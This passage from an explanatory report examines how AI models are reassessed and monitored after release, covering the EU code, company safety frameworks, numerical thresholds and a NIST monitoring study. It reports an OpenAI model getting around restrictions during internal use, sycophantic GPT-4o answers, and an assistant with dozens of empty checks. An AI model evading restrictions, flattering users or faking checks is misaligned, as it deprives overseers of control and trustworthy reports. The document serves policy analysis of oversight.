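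A signatory has to update the report if there are good reasons to think the original safety argument no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools, a serious incident or a large increase in the computing power used for each answer. For its most capable models, it generally has to send an update at least every six months.

The code is therefore stricter than Article 72 about when a model must be reassessed, but less strict than an FDA plan about which results are acceptable. The FDA can refuse to authorise a plan whose limits are too loose, and the manufacturer then can't use it. Under the code, a developer sets its own limit and can release the model once it has reported to the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to intervene after release by requesting information, obtaining access to the model or ordering a recall.

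### Crossing a threshold without new weights

The code's list includes new tools because what people can do with a model depends on more than its weights. In the March 2023 happy-number test, for example, GPT-4 was about three times as accurate, with the same weights, when the prompt asked for step-by-step work. Anyone who had tested only the simpler prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

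Tools can have a similar effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Months after release, someone writes a program that checks each step and lets the model try once more after a failure. If the checks are reliable and the two attempts are independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the model completes the whole task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If the developer's threshold for stronger safeguards was a 50% success rate, the model has now crossed it without any change to its weights.

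Real gains are usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and many steps are hard to check, but they are still gains. Probes that watch an endpoint for changes would correctly report none, and pinning the model version doesn't prevent these gains either. The developer has to repeat its capability tests from time to time with the best prompts and tools then available. It can also set its alarm level below the real danger level, to leave room for improvements it can't foresee.

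Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each make some allowance for this in their safety frameworks. They revise these documents often, so the 2024 and 2025 versions show what kinds of trigger the companies have used but may not match the terms in force in December 2026.

| Framework | What triggered a new assessment | Who decided | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Stronger safeguards, or withdrawal of the model if interim measures were not enough |
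| OpenAI, April 2025 | A significant change in how people could use a model, such as new features or fine-tuning, or an unexpectedly large gain from a small update | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Safeguards sufficient for the new risk level |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | Internal governance bodies, under the version of February 2025 | A plan for stronger security and limits on deployment |

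Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The advantage of a calendar-based rule is that the company checks for improvements even if nobody has noticed one. But six months is an arbitrary period. Someone could publish a powerful new tool the week after an assessment, or the company could run an expensive test after six months of little change and find nothing. OpenAI's trigger avoids unnecessary tests, but it depends on the company recognising that a change is significant, and it is less suited to tools that outsiders build.

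Under all three frameworks, the company that wanted to sell the model also decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. Those decisions may have been right, but outsiders had to rely on what the company published to judge them.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a few employees' use of a model led to a reassessment. OpenAI had trained the model to work by itself for very long periods and had given staff limited, monitored access. They saw it get around restrictions that the pre-release tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access.

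OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

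The pause was easier than a recall would have been because only a small number of employees depended on the model, which is a good argument for starting with limited access. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report the number of incidents before or after them or say how many situations it replayed, and it judged the severity of the remaining failures itself. Several quiet weeks could also mean that fewer people were giving the model difficult tasks.

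The account gives no numerical threshold. Setting one would have been hard because nobody had a test for this behaviour until staff had seen it. The EU code's main report might not have covered the model either, because it is due before a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI was using this one internally.

### Numerical limits and judgement

A numerical limit is hardest to ignore when it is set before anyone sees the results. Because the X-ray company set its limit at 85% in advance, it can't decide after a disappointing test that 82% is close enough. If OpenAI had set a maximum rate of flattering answers in early 2025 and tested for it, releasing that April's GPT-4o update on the strength of users' approval would have been much harder.

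A numerical limit is useful only if the test used to check it is reliable. Suppose a rule requires a model to give harmful answers less than 1% of the time. A model that gives them exactly 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of completing 300 independent test prompts with no harmful answers detected (0.99³⁰⁰). Easier prompts raise that chance, and a grader that misses half of the harmful answers raises it to about 22%. Two companies could both report that they met the limit when one model was several times as dangerous as the other. A useful numerical rule therefore has to specify the test set, the grader's error rate and the margin of error as well as the limit.

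Judgement is better at catching problems that nobody expected. The term "serious harm to health" covers failures that no list of tests would include, and OpenAI's staff could see without a score that a model should not be escaping its restrictions. But a company can also find reasons to disregard a judgement, as OpenAI did when it overruled its GPT-4o testers.

Numbers make sense where the purpose is narrow and the right answer is clear, as in detecting collapsed lungs, along with a person who can stop a release for other reasons. For general models, numbers are still useful for known failures, such as complying with a particular kind of dangerous request, but are a much weaker measure of whether the model is safe overall.

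### The case for binding duties, and the costs

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the practical problems that would arise under any duty to monitor AI after release, though it creates no duties itself. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

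Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, which are basic performance, infrastructure reliability, people's interactions with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Participants' concerns about people's interactions with AI systems were the most varied. For compliance, they were mainly unsure what to monitor, whereas for basic performance they were unsure how to monitor it. They said they lacked agreed baselines and asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Article 72 leaves the same gaps.

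The report also includes many of the arguments for binding rules. Participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, that much of the relevant information is proprietary, and that competition rewards speed. One asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Earlier cases support these concerns. Users noticed the faults in Claude before Anthropic's own tests detected them, and OpenAI stopped publishing a separate sycophancy score within about a year of promising to test for it. Voluntary promises like OpenAI's are hard to enforce when the public can't see whether the company has kept them.

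The report is weaker evidence about how common these problems are, because it is based on anonymous comments from people who chose to attend. A frequently mentioned problem also isn't necessarily serious, and the report includes no tests of solutions.

The simplest objection to requiring monitoring is its cost. Detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 harmful answers per 100,000 takes roughly 90,000 labelled turns, as calculated earlier. If a person needs one minute for each, that is 1,500 hours, or most of a year for one employee. A large developer can easily afford this, but a company with ten staff may not be able to. Workshop participants also complained that approval for even a low-risk study of users can take months, by which time the product may have changed. A monitoring duty that grows with a system's risk, as intended in Article 72, is fairer than one standard for everyone.

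Privacy is harder to deal with, because the conversations that best reveal harm are often the most sensitive. Rao and colleagues cite work warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that even timestamps could help identify a user. This is a good reason not to send raw conversations to a regulator, but a much weaker reason to avoid outside checks altogether. An inspector could examine records at the company's offices, run new test prompts against the live service, or watch the company grade a random sample. The company could also publish totals without the underlying conversations.

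The best argument against putting a single numerical threshold into law for all general models is that it would be falsely precise. Existing tests don't measure the models' risks well enough, and a company that has to meet a fixed score will train its models to reach it. The law can avoid this by setting the procedure instead. It could require each developer to record a baseline, state its limits and margins of error before testing, repeat the tests after specified changes and at fixed intervals, and keep the results for an outside inspector. The developer would still choose many of the numbers, but it couldn't secretly change them after a bad result.

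An outside check also has to be competent. An inspector who only confirms that a monitoring plan exists would have passed the personal assistant in Wu's study, despite its dozens of empty checks. The inspector would learn far more by watching whether the company's monitor catches a deliberately faulty model than by reading the plan.
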